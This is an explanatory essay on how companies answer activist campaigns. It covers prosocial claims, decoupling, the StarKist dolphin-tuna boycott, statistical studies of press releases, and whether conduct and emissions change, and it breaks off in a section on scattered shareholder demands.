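# How companies answer activist attacks: claims of social responsibility, other public replies, and the case of AI developers

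## What can a company do when activists attack it?

An activist attack is a public campaign in which people outside a company's management blame the company for something and demand that it change. It may be a boycott, a protest, an accusing report or an open letter. Targets have included tuna canners, oil companies, brewers and, in recent years, AI developers. Each had to decide whether to answer, what to say, and whether to change anything. Much of the research on those decisions concerns boycotts of large companies, because a boycott has a date, a target and a demand, so scholars can count it.

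### Why activists go after companies

Activists can try to force a company to change without relying on lawmakers or law enforcement, which Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, calls "private politics". In 2000, for example, Greenpeace objected to Coca-Cola's dispensing machines because their refrigerant gases contribute to global warming. It launched a boycott before the Sydney Olympics, which Coca-Cola was sponsoring, rather than lobbying the Australian government or the US Congress. It also gave the public a poster of Coca-Cola's polar bears on a melting ice cap. The company promised to stop using the gases by the 2004 Athens games.

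Lobbying governments is slow, and companies are good at it too. Balsiger (2014) points out in *Managing Protest* that on many issues no single state has the authority to act. Companies are also hard to influence by ordinary means, because a few senior managers make the decisions and outsiders who own no shares have few regular channels to them (King 2011, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*).

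A boycott is meant to cut sales, and sometimes it does. When Greenpeace campaigned in 1995 against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, sales at German Shell stations fell by 20 to 30 percent, according to Baron. Such a drop seems to be unusual. The management scholar Brayden King says in *Do Boycotts Work?*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue. Shoppers buy out of habit, and many boycotters were never customers, such as animal-rights campaigners who boycott a fried-chicken chain.

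A boycott damages a company by attaching an accusation to a name the company has spent heavily to associate with some virtue. Newspapers that report the boycott spread the accusation to investors, employees and officials, few of whom would have noticed lost sales. King calls this "mediated disruption", because it works through third parties, and distinguishes it from "market disruption", which is direct harm to the company's resources, though the two are connected. The Kellogg School of Management, where King teaches, summarises his study of 177 firms boycotted between 1990 and 2005. Their share prices fell by half a percent on average after the announcement, and by 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage if the boycott went on. About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession, but that figure probably overstates how often boycotts succeed, since the study included only those that had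 caught the attention of major national newspapers. Baron suspects that a count of all attempts would show most of them failing.

### Images, promises and conduct

The company is therefore largely defending an image. Impression management is whatever a person or organisation does to shape how others see it. The sociologist Erving Goffman set out the idea for individuals in 1959. According to TheoryHub's *Self-Presentation Theory*, he compared everyday life to the theatre, with a front stage where people perform routines for an audience and a backstage the audience can't see. He did not mean this as an accusation. According to Simply Psychology's *Impression Management*, he thought people have to project some public identity so that others know how to behave towards them.

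Scholars of organisations later applied the idea to firms, whose performances are press releases, advertisements and annual reports. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013), a study of 221 boycotts, describes a boycott as a contest of performances in which activists try to damage the company's image and the company tries to restore it. The company can make a prosocial claim, a public statement that it does something good for society, whether or not that bears on the accusation. It can usually find material for such claims in its corporate social responsibility (CSR) work, meaning its voluntary social and environmental policies and its reports about them. A concession, by contrast, gives the activists some or all of what they demanded.

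Replies also differ in whether the company does more than communicate. Balsiger calls a tactic symbolic if it consists merely of communication and substantive if it consists of concrete action. By that definition, a donation is substantive even if the conduct under attack continues. For judging an answer to an accusation, it is more useful to call a reply substantive if it changes that conduct, and symbolic if it changes what the company says or displays but not the conduct itself.

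A symbolic reply can be honest under this definition. A factory owner who answers a complaint about smoke by paying for a school has really paid for the school. A company that is falsely accused has no conduct to correct, so a truthful denial, though symbolic, is the right reply.

A company runs into trouble when it announces a change but doesn't make it. A lasting gap of this kind is called decoupling. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them to. Having these structures brings legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival, whether or not they suit the daily work. An organisation can keep both its legitimacy and its working habits by letting its daily work differ from its formal structure.

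The term now covers two gaps. In a policy–practice gap, the company does not do what its policy says. For example, it bans child labour in its suppliers' factories but never sends an inspector. In a means–ends gap, the company carries out the policy but does not get the promised result. For example, the inspectors visit every factory, but the children go to work in unregistered workshops instead.

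### Five replies

Balsiger sorts corporate reactions into six strategies, one of which, prevention, mostly comes before any attack. A company already under attack has five main replies.

| Reply | What it costs | What it signals |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | The price of the change, and the argument | The activists were right, or at least strong |
| Answer the charge | Keeps the accusation in the news, and the facts have to hold up | The company takes the charge seriously and thinks it wrong or overstated |
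| Attack the accuser | Lawyers, publicity, and the risk of looking like a bully | The company denies that the activists deserve a hearing |
| Stay silent | Little at first, but the accusation stands | Hard to read: contempt, guilt or indecision |
| Talk about other good works | Advertising or donations, and a standard that critics can quote back | The company is a good citizen, whatever the truth of the charge |

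King observes that even when a company gets its rebuttal into the press, the coverage tends to make it look defensive, which hurts its image further. (A separate body of work, crisis communication theory, covers how a company should word such an answer.) McDonnell and King think prosocial claims appeal to companies because they dilute the accusation without repeating it or conceding that the activists have a case. Attacking the accuser can backfire because, according to Baron, a combative style is one of the things that make a company a good target. Balsiger judges that silence often benefits a company, because activists concentrate on big firms and on firms that show some willingness to respond, and can then hold managers to their own declarations.

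Companies rarely use only one response. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a boycott, demanding that it give black-owned banks, wholesalers and suppliers 15 percent of its business. The company sent a black vice president to hold press conferences about its minority programmes in the cities where Jackson was appearing. Meanwhile, the chairman refused to meet Jackson. In Baron's account, this combination of reply and silence worked. After a meeting in September 1983, Jackson attributed his earlier criticism to "a failure of communication".

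### The tuna boycott

The campaign against StarKist, a tuna brand then owned by the food company H.J. Heinz, drew all five replies, some from Heinz and some from others in the industry.

In the eastern Pacific, large yellowfin tuna swim beneath herds of dolphins. *Dolphin Demise* (1989), in the Los Angeles Times, describes how crews used helicopters, speedboats and small explosives to herd the dolphins, then drew a net nearly a mile long around them and the fish. Dolphins drowned when a net collapsed. The government estimated nearly 100,000 such deaths a year, of which American law allowed the US fleet 20,500. David Phillips, who led the dolphin campaign at the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group in San Francisco, recalled that both parties in Congress supported this arrangement (Tamm, 2018, *Interview with Dave Phillips, Director and Dolphin Defender*). His group therefore targeted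 the largest tuna company in the world.

Accounts disagree about when the boycott began. McDonnell and King date it to 1982 and say that it lasted three years, so it would have ended five years before Heinz gave in. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *United States consumers boycott tuna to protect dolphins, 1988-1990* gives 11 April 1988. The Los Angeles Times article of 1989 also places the call for a boycott in 1988, and Danaher and Mark, in *Flipper vs. WTO*, count two years of campaigning before the concession of April 1990. The later date is almost certainly right. The Earth Island Institute was founded in 1982, which may explain the earlier date.

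Industry spokesmen answered the charge by telling the Los Angeles Times that American crews released more than 99 percent of encircled dolphins alive. Critics said American boats were still killing about 18,000 a year. Both figures can be true if the crews encircled dolphins at least 1.8 million times a year (the same animal may well count more than once). The release rate was evidence of the crews' skill in freeing dolphins, but it did not address the objection to encircling them in the first place.

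Attacks on the accusers were mild and came from a trade body, the U.S. Tuna Foundation. *'Dolphin Kill' Label Sought for Tuna Cans*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the foundation's David Burney told a congressional panel that animal-protection groups had exaggerated dolphin deaths and that the labelling bills it was considering would support the boycott.

StarKist's good works were related to the problem it was criticised for. Days before a protest at Heinz's annual meeting, the company announced that it would fund research into sound and electromagnetic signals that might calm dolphins and guide them out of the nets. A spokesman said that the timing was unrelated to the protest and that Heinz had been studying the idea since the start of the year. The protest's organiser called the announcement "a public relations scam", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Star-Kist to Fund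 Research to Lower Dolphin Killings*. The timing fits the organiser's view but doesn't disprove the spokesman's account. The reply was symbolic at first because it did not change which tuna StarKist bought, though the research might have saved dolphins later if the signals had worked.

Talk of responsibility also made Heinz's chief executive, Anthony O'Reilly, a target. Phillips remembered finding a profile of O'Reilly in an airline magazine, on the need for companies to be more socially responsible. Phillips concluded that O'Reilly was the man to press, and the campaign "amped up the pressure on him".

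Jerry Moss, a record company founder whose wife had joined the campaign, flew to Pittsburgh and had a long lunch with O'Reilly. The Global Nonviolent Action Database records that Moss then heard nothing for several months. He had told Phillips that perhaps nothing would come of it.

When StarKist did get in touch, by Phillips's account, it suggested partial concessions, either a phase-out over five years or a dolphin-safe product that consumers could choose. Earth Island refused both, and O'Reilly decided to accept its terms in full. On 12 April 1990 StarKist announced that it "will not purchase any tuna caught in association with dolphins". Newspapers reported the announcement a week before 22 April, the date the database gives for it. O'Reilly estimated the cost to consumers at "a couple or more cents" a can. StarKist's main rivals, Bumble Bee and Chicken of the Sea, followed within hours,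 as the Deseret News reported in *Tuna Canners Net Praise with Dolphin Policy*.

Lost sales do not obviously explain the decision. The Holmes Report's *Boycotts Contest or Cave* (1992) says that StarKist's profits rose from $115 million to $145 million during the boycott. They might have risen more without it, and Reason's *Sorry, Charley* (1990) says that the canners feared for their growth in an expanding market. But the campaigners had never counted on lost revenue. McDonnell and King quote Earth Island's director as saying that the aim was to brand a company that wished to look "health-conscious and caring" as the world's largest slaughterer of dolphins. According to Phillips, O'Reilly also expected StarKist to profit from being the only dolphin-safe brand, but any such advantage lasted only an afternoon.

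Activists wanted to see the promise kept. Two days after the announcement, protesters in California were urging shoppers to avoid tuna until cans marked "dolphin safe" reached the shelves, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tuna Boycott Not Over Yet, Activists Say* (1990). They were guarding against a policy–practice gap. By December, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), environmental groups were satisfied with StarKist's performance but had doubts about Bumble Bee, which had recently traded attacks with Earth Island in full-page newspaper advertisements. Decades later, *How 'dolphin safe' is canned tuna, really?* (Ebersole, 2021) reported claims that all three brands' "dolphin safe" labels were misleading shoppers.

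A means–ends gap opened sooner, because StarKist could keep its word while other buyers paid for the same fishing. On the day of the concession, the head of the American Tunaboat Association predicted that foreign boats would sell their catch outside the United States, and by December Earth Island was complaining that Italian canneries were buying up the cheap yellowfin. Dolphin deaths did eventually fall, from 80,000 to 100,000 a year in the late 1980s to 880 in 2012, according to Phillips (2015), *25th Anniversary of Dolphin Safe Tuna*. It is hard to say how much of that fall was due to StarKist, because its rivals had also changed their buying and Congress had written a dolphin-safe label into law before the end of 1990.

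## Do boycotted companies talk more about their good works?

It is hard to prove from a single case, such as StarKist's dolphin research, that a company announced a good work because activists had attacked it. Coincidences should even out across a few hundred companies, so if boycotted companies announce more good works than similar companies do over the same months, the attacks are probably part of the reason. McDonnell and King made this comparison for boycotts that American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005.

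### Counting the press releases

The study's research assistants searched six national newspapers for the word "boycott" and found 195 boycotts of publicly traded companies, with 237 targets. The final sample of 221 excludes 16 targets that had incomplete financial records or were bought by another company that year. The boycotts varied widely in how much they could hurt a company. In 2001 the Rainbow/PUSH Coalition, Jesse Jackson's civil rights group, boycotted Toyota over a racially offensive commercial. In 1996 the American String Teachers Association called for a boycott of Burger King over a commercial that made cellists look nerdy.

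For each target, coders went through the company's press releases on the two largest wire services from the six months before and the six months after the boycott was announced. They counted every release in which the company associated itself with something socially beneficial, such as disaster relief, education, environmental protection or the arts. They left out releases whose timing the company did not control, such as news that it had won an award. They found 1,283 prosocial claims in total.

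The average target made 2.42 prosocial claims before the boycott and 3.37 after it, a rise of 39 percent. The number of other press releases hardly changed (about 54 before, 53 after), so companies were not issuing more releases of every kind. Even after a boycott, only about one release in seventeen made a prosocial claim.

### Difference-in-differences

A rise like this proves little by itself, because companies in general may have been talking more about social responsibility over the years. The time of year can also affect the count. If activists announce a boycott in August, Christmas charity falls in the "after" half.

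Difference-in-differences is a way to remove such influences. It compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group, which is used to estimate how much the affected group would have changed anyway. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the boycott both would have changed by about the same amount.

McDonnell and King therefore matched each target with a comparison company. They drew three companies at random from the 500 largest public companies of that year, all with the same standing as the target in *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired companies. They kept the one whose number of prosocial claims in the six months before the boycott was closest to the target's, and used size to break ties. The resulting 221 companies did not differ significantly from the targets in size, profitability or reputation.

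| Average number of prosocial claims | Six months before | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boycotted companies | 2.42 | 3.37 | +0.95 |
| Matched companies | 2.61 | about 2.41 | about −0.20 |
| Gap between the two | −0.19 | about +0.96 | about +1.15 |

(The article does not print the figure of 2.41, but it follows from the average for all 442 companies after the boycott, which was 2.89. Since the two groups are equally large, the matched companies must have averaged 2 × 2.89 − 3.37.)

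The bottom right-hand cell shows the difference between the two differences, 0.95 − (−0.20) = 1.15. A boycott is associated with slightly more than one extra press release in half a year.

The main estimate is that the targets made claims at a rate about 58 percent higher than if their rate had changed in the same proportion as their matches' rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 31 to 89 percent. It comes from a regression designed for counts, which adjusts for each company's stable characteristics and for how many other press releases it issued. The difference-in-differences coefficient is 0.455, with a standard error of 0.094. This coefficient is the natural logarithm of a ratio, and e^0.455 is about 1.58.

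The raw averages give a similar result. The targets' claims rose from an average of 2.42 to 3.37, a factor of 1.39, while those of the matched companies fell from 2.61 to 2.41, a factor of 0.92. Dividing the first factor by the second gives 1.51.

### How far to trust the comparison

The matching may have produced part of the gap. If targets make more claims than large companies in general, then choosing the most similar of three random companies will tend to select ones that made more claims than usual in that half-year. Those companies will later fall back to their normal level, which would explain some of the decline of 0.20. This can't account for the main result, though. In an earlier draft of the study, McDonnell and King compared 168 targets with large companies picked at random, regardless of their previous claims. The targets rose from 3.30 claims to 4.31 and the others by only 0.17,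 a gap of 0.84.

The choice of industries doesn't seem to matter much either. The main analysis ignores industry, partly because a boycott of one company can embarrass its rivals, who might then make claims of their own. McDonnell and King also matched each of 50 randomly chosen targets with a rival in the same industry. The rivals' claims fell slightly, from 2.10 to 1.86, and the estimates were similar to those in the main analysis.

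It is harder to separate the effect of the boycott from the effect of whatever provoked it. Activists often respond to a scandal, and a company with a scandal might publicise its charity even if nobody called for a boycott. The matched companies had no such scandal, as far as anyone checked. The data also cover only one period before the boycotts, so they can't show whether the two groups were already diverging. The evidence is good that companies under public attack talk more about their good works, but weaker that the call for a boycott causes them to do so.

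Targets also varied widely around the average. One made 17 more claims after the boycott than before it, and another made 12 fewer.

### Which companies talk more?

McDonnell and King then looked only at the 221 targets to see which made the most claims after the boycott. Newspaper coverage, reputation and previous claims all had positive coefficients, but the percentages in the article's text do not quite match those coefficients.

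| | Coefficient | Increase in claims that it implies | Increase given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each further newspaper article about the boycott | 0.130 | 14% | 12% |
| Each step up in reputation | 0.0898 | 9% | 30%, for the top tier against the middle tier |
| Each prosocial claim made before the boycott | 0.133 | 14% | "1.30" |

The reputation scale has four levels: unranked by *Fortune*, then the bottom, middle and top thirds of its ranking. The top third is one step above the middle third, so the text should give 9 percent. A figure of 30 percent matches a rise of three steps, from unranked to the top third, since e^(3 × 0.0898) is about 1.31. The "1.30" for previous claims looks like a mistake. None of these discrepancies reverses a finding, but the reputation result is weaker than it appears. The paper reports it as significant at the 5 percent level, but the coefficient is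 only 1.6 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about 2. The result is stronger in a fuller model, where it applies only to companies that had made no claims before the boycott.

The coverage result also deserves some caution. The average boycott received fewer than two articles on the paper's measure, which excludes the first day's reports and any about a concession. In the raw data, coverage has almost no correlation with later claims (−0.02). The relationship appears once the model controls for factors such as industry, issue and company size. That can happen for good reasons, but it means the result depends more on the choice of model than the overall rise in claims does.

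The finding on previous claims mostly shows that companies that made many claims before a boycott kept making many afterwards, which one would expect without any boycott. It does not show that they added more. In the draft, McDonnell and King analysed the change in claims instead of the later total, and companies with many previous claims did not on average add more than others.

### Threat amplification and buffering

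The authors also propose two ways in which a company's past affects its reaction. The first, "threat amplification", is that companies rely more on the kind of performance they already know when an attack is more threatening. A press office that regularly writes about scholarships and food banks can easily write more, and its audience expects it to. Based on the model's coefficients, each additional newspaper article is associated with about 9 percent more claims from a company that had made none before the boycott, and about 18 percent more from one that had made three. Among companies with three earlier claims, those with heavy coverage were more than twice as likely to make four or more claims afterwards as those with light coverage.

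"Buffering" has the opposite effect. A highly regarded company that has already publicised many good works may feel protected and react less. The study illustrates this with the predicted chance that a company makes at least four claims after the boycott. If it had made none before, the chance is about 8 percent for a company in the top third for reputation and below 1 percent for an unranked one. With six previous claims, the chance is around 30 percent whatever the company's reputation. With ten, it is nearly 70 percent for the unranked company and a little over 50 percent for the one in the top third.

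A company that made ten claims before a boycott and four afterward has cut back, so these probabilities are a poor guide to how companies react. More seriously, McDonnell and King found the opposite in the draft, where reputable companies with many earlier claims added the most. Their explanation was that such companies have an image of virtue to defend. The draft used fewer companies and a different statistical model. Both explanations are plausible, and neither version measured what executives thought, so buffering is best regarded as unsettled.

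The draft also reports that conceding to activists and making more prosocial claims were practically uncorrelated. Companies that refused to concede did not make more of these claims, as one would expect if companies generally used them as a substitute for giving in.

### More releases, but the same kind

None of the press releases issued after a boycott mentioned the boycott. McDonnell and King take this as a sign that companies want to distract their audience from the accusation. That explanation fits the facts, but a press release about a literacy programme would be unlikely to mention a boycott anyway.

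The later releases were also much like the earlier ones, with no significant difference in length, in how likely they were to report a donation, in the sums donated or in how often the company worked with a partner. The paper's explanation is that large companies have public relations departments that produce such releases in a standard way. These departments seem to produce more of them when the company is attacked.

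*Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving*, from Georgetown University, McDonnell's employer at the time, reported that boycotts lead well-regarded companies to raise their philanthropy by up to 30 percent, and that targets increased their public statements about good works by up to 12 percent. Both numbers seem to come from the journal article, where they have other meanings. The 30 percent compares the press releases of companies with different reputations and does not measure giving. The 12 percent is the increase for each additional newspaper article.

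Giving may still have risen. If companies issue more releases and the typical release reports a gift of the same size as before, the total of announced gifts goes up. But a company that supports forty charities and normally announces two can announce four without giving any more money. Finding out whether the companies gave more or only announced more would require examining their charitable accounts, which this study did not do.

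The study also did not cover advertisements, websites, annual reports or private assurances to investors, or measure whether a company changed the conduct under attack. It included only boycotts reported in a major newspaper. McDonnell and King suspect that the targets of unreported boycotts did nothing, and if they are right, the average response across all boycotts, reported or not, is smaller than 58 percent.

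### Committees and reports

Some companies respond to repeated attacks with measures more permanent than a press release. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009 and recorded when each first published a CSR report and when it first made a board committee responsible for social issues. Over that period, the share of companies with such a committee rose from about 13 to 28 percent, and the share with a report rose from almost none to about 26 percent, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015).

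The researchers counted two kinds of challenge, boycotts and shareholder proposals. They found 210 boycotts. A shareholder proposal is a written demand that shareholders vote on at the company's annual meeting. At the time, activists could submit one if they had held $2,000 worth of stock for a year. These proposals almost never win, and those that do are seldom binding, but they bring an issue to management's attention.

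Each boycott in the previous year raised the odds that a company would set up a committee by about 65 percent (coefficient 0.502; e^0.502 ≈ 1.65). Boycotts did not predict a first CSR report, but each shareholder proposal raised the odds of one by about 21 percent. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that a boycott threatens a company's reputation, so the company appoints people to deal with activists, whereas a proposal worries investors, who want information. They had not predicted this pattern, and only 44 companies in the sample set up a committee. When they estimated both outcomes together, the coefficient linking boycotts to committees fell to 1.7 times its standard error, and proposals also predicted committees.

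Few of these changes were direct concessions. Activist shareholders submitted 194 proposals asking companies to issue or expand a CSR report, but only three companies issued their first report in the year after such a request. The shareholders never proposed a committee.

A committee does not by itself change the conduct that activists object to, so by the definition used here it is a symbolic reply. McDonnell and colleagues argue that it can still change how the company treats the next activist. They scored each company's answers to shareholder proposals on social issues. A company scored +1 if it agreed to every proposal, and −1 if it asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, for permission to keep every one off the ballot. Using difference-in-differences again, they compared companies that had adopted a report or a committee with similar companies that had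 not. The adopters' scores rose by 0.23 relative to the others', and a gap of about that size remained four years later.

The matched companies' score fell by about 0.15, so the adopters' own score rose by less than 0.09. Most of the gap between the two groups arose because the matched companies became less welcoming. The adopters' ratings for social responsibility did not show a similar improvement.

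Still, activists can make use of a committee or a report. King told Kellogg Insight that a company has to hire experts, often former activists, to write a CSR report, and that these people then champion the cause inside the company. The researchers' example is Nike, which for years denied responsibility for conditions in the factories that made its shoes. After protests at more than 40 universities, it adopted a code of conduct for those factories in 1999. In 2001 it published its first CSR report and set up a board committee with four independent directors.

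### Replies on social media

The boycott study's data end in 2005, before companies had Twitter accounts. Nobody seems to have directly replicated it with newer boycotts, but two studies examine what companies post after other kinds of bad publicity.

*Corporate Use of Social Media After ESG Incidents* (Pu, Shan and Yuan, 2025) examined companies' daily social media posts after environmental, social and governance failures. Companies posted significantly more after an incident, especially if they sold to consumers or the incident was serious. Some of the additional posts were about the incident and others were on unrelated matters. The unrelated posts resemble the press releases after boycotts, although they may not all be about good works. The posts about the incident have no counterpart in the boycott study, perhaps because customers can bring up the incident in reply to anything a company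 posts.

The other study, Fritsch, Zhang and Zheng's *Responding to Climate Change Crises* (2025), found that companies tend to tweet about climate soon after the news covers a climate-related incident involving them. It drew on 136,899 climate tweets from 2007 to 2020, according to CUHK Business School's *Weathering the media storm over the sustainability crisis*. The researchers distinguished "hard" tweets, which contain facts that outsiders can check, such as emissions figures, from "soft" ones, which express concern or good intentions. Companies tended to post soft tweets about incidents that only local media or small campaign groups had noticed, hard tweets about incidents in the national media, and both kinds about incidents in the international media.

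The universities' summaries leave the size of the effect unclear. CUHK Business School reports a 37 percent increase in hard tweets within three days of an incident, while NTU's *When Climate Crises Hit, What Do Companies Say?* (2025) gives the same figure for climate statements in general.

Fritsch and colleagues also found that companies whose earlier reports contained hard climate information were more likely to respond. According to CUHK Business School, those that had never published such a report mostly kept quiet. Companies whose reports had not been checked by an outside auditor sometimes answered bad news unrelated to the environment by citing facts about their climate record, as the boycotted companies had done with their press releases.

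## Does conduct change as well?

A company that publicises its scholarships after a boycott may also be cleaning up the factory that activists complained about. McDonnell and King counted press releases and did not look at factories, so their results don't rule this out. Companies don't always talk, and they sometimes change their conduct, though critics of business often assume that they talk instead of changing.

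Much of the research on conduct uses greenhouse gas emissions, because researchers can compare them across thousands of companies, which they can't do with the treatment of hens. The results depend a good deal on which emissions the researchers count.

### Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions

Companies report their emissions under three headings. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and lorries. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, heat or cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions along the chain from its suppliers to its customers. For a bakery, the gas in the ovens and the diesel in the delivery vans fall under Scope 1, the electricity for the mixers under Scope 2, and the fertiliser on the wheat fields under Scope 3.

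If the bakery sells its vans and hires a haulier, its Scope 1 emissions fall and its Scope 3 emissions rise, but the haulier burns the same amount of diesel. A fall in Scope 1 alone is therefore weak evidence that total emissions have fallen.

Researchers also distinguish the level of emissions, in tonnes, from their intensity, usually tonnes per dollar of revenue. A company that doubles its sales while its emissions grow by 50% emits more but has a lower intensity. Intensity can also fall because the company raised its prices.

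### Companies accused of misleading claims

The largest body of evidence concerns non-governmental organisations (NGOs) such as Greenpeace that accuse companies of making themselves look better than they are. *The Value of NGO Activism* (Brendel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,212 such allegations, made by 329 NGOs against 287 listed companies between 2011 and 2022. Nestlé faced 77 of them and Coca-Cola 70. About 30 percent of all the allegations concerned climate change and 22 percent consumer health. Most of the disputed company claims appeared on packaging, in advertisements or in other material for customers.

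The researchers looked for a company's reply in the press within two months of each allegation and found one in only 10 percent of cases, typically because a journalist had asked for a comment. Companies resisted the charge in 6 percent of cases and conceded at least part of it in 4 percent. This does not contradict the finding that boycotted companies issue more press releases about their good works, because those releases never mentioned the boycott and so were not replies to it.

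Brendel and colleagues compared each company's emissions before and after it first faced an allegation about its climate claims with those of companies that never faced one. Relative to that group, Scope 1 emissions fell by about 12 percent over the following two years and Scope 2 emissions by about 10 percent, though the Scope 2 result is only weakly significant. Scope 3 emissions rose by about 25 percent.

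The researchers conclude that the rise in supply-chain emissions entirely offset the other reductions. They reason that the coefficients for Scope 1 (−0.123) and Scope 2 (−0.101) add up to −0.224, which nearly cancels the +0.226 for Scope 3. But these coefficients describe proportional changes in three different totals, so adding them does not give a number of tonnes. Two invented companies, whose emissions change by the average percentages, illustrate the problem.

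| | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food company, before | 100 | 50 | 500 | |
| Change | −12 | −5 | +125 | +108 |
| Power company, before | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | |
| Change | −120 | −1 | +25 | −96 |

In total, the food company emits more and the power company emits less. The study therefore gives good reason to suspect that companies moved some emissions to their suppliers, but it does not show that the net effect was zero.

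A company can shift emissions to a supplier by selling a polluting plant and continuing to buy its output. Duchin, Gao and Qu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, found that companies under environmental pressure sell polluting plants to buyers with which they have supply-chain or joint-venture ties. A company's reported Scope 3 emissions may also rise for a more innocent reason. After being accused of understating its effect on the climate, the company may start counting suppliers it used to leave out, which raises the figure even though nobody is emitting more.

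Investors may have contributed to the change. Some countries have stewardship codes, which ask institutional investors to monitor the companies they own and press them to improve. Where investors covered by these codes held a larger share of the stock, Scope 1 intensity fell by about 10 percent after an allegation, compared with a statistically insignificant 3 percent elsewhere. The level of Scope 1 emissions, however, fell by about 8 percent in both groups. The rise in Scope 3 emissions was also concentrated in companies where these investors held more of the stock. They may have pushed companies to shift emissions into Scope 3, or only to count Scope 3 emissions more fully.

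NGOs also targeted large, prominent companies and heavy emitters rather than choosing at random, and some of these companies may have been planning to cut emissions anyway. The researchers acknowledge that nothing in their setting works like an experiment. Still, most of these companies stayed silent and their own emissions fell, which doesn't fit the usual complaint that companies talk without acting.

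### After another company's disaster

When a refinery explodes, regulators, neighbours and investors may begin to worry about its competitors too, even though those companies have done nothing wrong. *Demand-driven Corporate Social Responsibility* (García Lara, Garcia Osma and colleagues, 2025) examines 12 industrial disasters between 2000 and 2013, including the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. It compares 426 competitors of the companies involved with 2,787 companies in industries that had no such disaster.

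The researchers used ratings that list a company's strengths and concerns in areas such as the environment, human rights and diversity. In the environmental category, concerns include toxic waste and damage to natural resources, and strengths include targets and plans. After a disaster, the overall ratings of the affected companies rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation relative to the others, because they gained strengths, mainly in diversity and human rights. There was no significant fall in their environmental concerns or rise in their environmental strengths.

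García Lara and colleagues then sorted the affected companies by what they had done within two years. They classed 24 percent as substantive, because their environmental concerns had decreased, and 42 percent as symbolic, because they had improved in other ways. The remaining 34 percent had done neither. These shares do not measure the effect of the disasters, since some companies would have cut their pollution without a disaster.

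Companies that made substantive changes increased their capital spending by about 4.4 percent of revenue, and their profit margins fell by about as much. Companies that made symbolic changes had no such increase in spending. Yet sustainable investment funds reduced their holdings only in companies that had made neither kind of change, so a manager could keep these investors without paying for a safer plant. Companies that made either kind of change also had better credit ratings afterwards.

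The label "symbolic" is a little unfair to some companies. The researchers apply it to any improvement outside the environmental category, but at least two of the disasters were explosions in coal mines. A mining company that responded by protecting its miners better would have changed the relevant conduct, yet the improvement could be recorded under employee relations and counted as symbolic. This probably doesn't overturn the main result, because the gains were in diversity and human rights, which have little to do with explosions.

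Public attention seems to have affected how companies responded. Environmental concerns at the affected companies fell after the disasters that people searched for most on Google, but rose slightly after less prominent ones. Companies with stronger corporate governance, more socially responsible investors or larger government subsidies (which bring official scrutiny) also reduced their environmental concerns.

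### The climate strikes of 2019

On 20 and 27 September 2019, millions of people around the world, many of them schoolchildren, marched for action on climate change. The marchers did not accuse particular companies, so the marches were not activist attacks as defined here. But some companies had a march outside their headquarters and others did not, which allows a useful comparison.

Santi and Torsin, in *Climate strikes and corporate emissions*, located 1,111 strikes in the United States and the headquarters of 579 companies that reported emissions. The 192 companies headquartered within 5 km of a strike afterwards cut their Scope 1 emissions by about 12 percent relative to the rest, and their Scope 2 emissions by 7 or 8 percent. The paper's text is inconsistent about whether the 12 percent refers to the level of emissions or their intensity, but the results table gives almost identical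 figures for both, about 11.7 percent for the level and 11.4 percent for intensity.

Several details fit the idea that the marches themselves had an effect. The reductions were larger where more people marched, and disappeared when the researchers widened the circle to 25 km. They were also concentrated in places where it did not rain on the day of the march, which matters because rain reduces turnout but has no obvious connection with a company's plans for its boilers.

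Santi and Torsin write that emissions at the two groups of companies were not already diverging before the strikes, but their Scope 1 estimates do not support this. Relative to the other companies, the nearby companies' emissions intensity was about 17 percent higher in 2016 than in 2019, and 7 percent higher in 2018 than in 2019. Both differences are statistically significant. Part of the 12 percent reduction therefore reflects high emissions in the earlier years. Measured from 2019, the reduction was between 5 and 7 percent in each of the next three years and about 15 percent in 2023.

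The pandemic is another problem, because the period after the strikes begins in 2020. The researchers usually placed a big city's strike at its city hall, so the nearby companies tended to have downtown headquarters, and downtown offices emptied in 2020. The reductions were also greatest in large cities and walkable districts, where one would expect large marches but also many people starting to work from home. The pandemic can't easily explain the result for rain, though, so the strikes may well have had some effect, probably a smaller one than the headline figure.

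The estimated total saving of 5.3 million tonnes is less certain still. It appears to come from applying the percentages to a typical company and multiplying by 192. The typical company near a strike emitted roughly 100,000 tonnes under Scope 1 and 190,000 under Scope 2, which gives savings of about 12,000 and 16,000 tonnes. But a few very large companies account for a large share of all emissions, and the researchers found little evidence of a reduction in the most polluting industries, while Scope 1 emissions in the cleaner industries fell by about 20 percent.

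### Too many demands at once

David, Bloom and Hillman (2007), in *Investor Activism, Managerial Responsiveness, and Corporate Social Performance*, found that companies receiving shareholder proposals on social issues went on to perform worse on those issues. Managers were more willing to settle with influential shareholders, but the settlements did not improve performance. The researchers suggested that managers spend money on resisting activists instead of improving performance. Another possible explanation is that activists are good at spotting companies whose conduct is about to get worse.

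Bams, van der Kroft and Maas (2026), in *Heterogeneous stakeholder pressure*, offer another explanation, which is that the demands pull managers in different directions. They measured how scattered the proposals to a company were in a given year, both across issues and across the kinds of people making them. Their index is one minus the sum of the squared shares. If a company receives two proposals on labour rights, one on carbon emissions and one on animal welfare, the index is

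1 − (2² + 1² + 1²) / 4² = 0.625.

If it receives nine on labour rights and one on emissions, the index is only 0.18.

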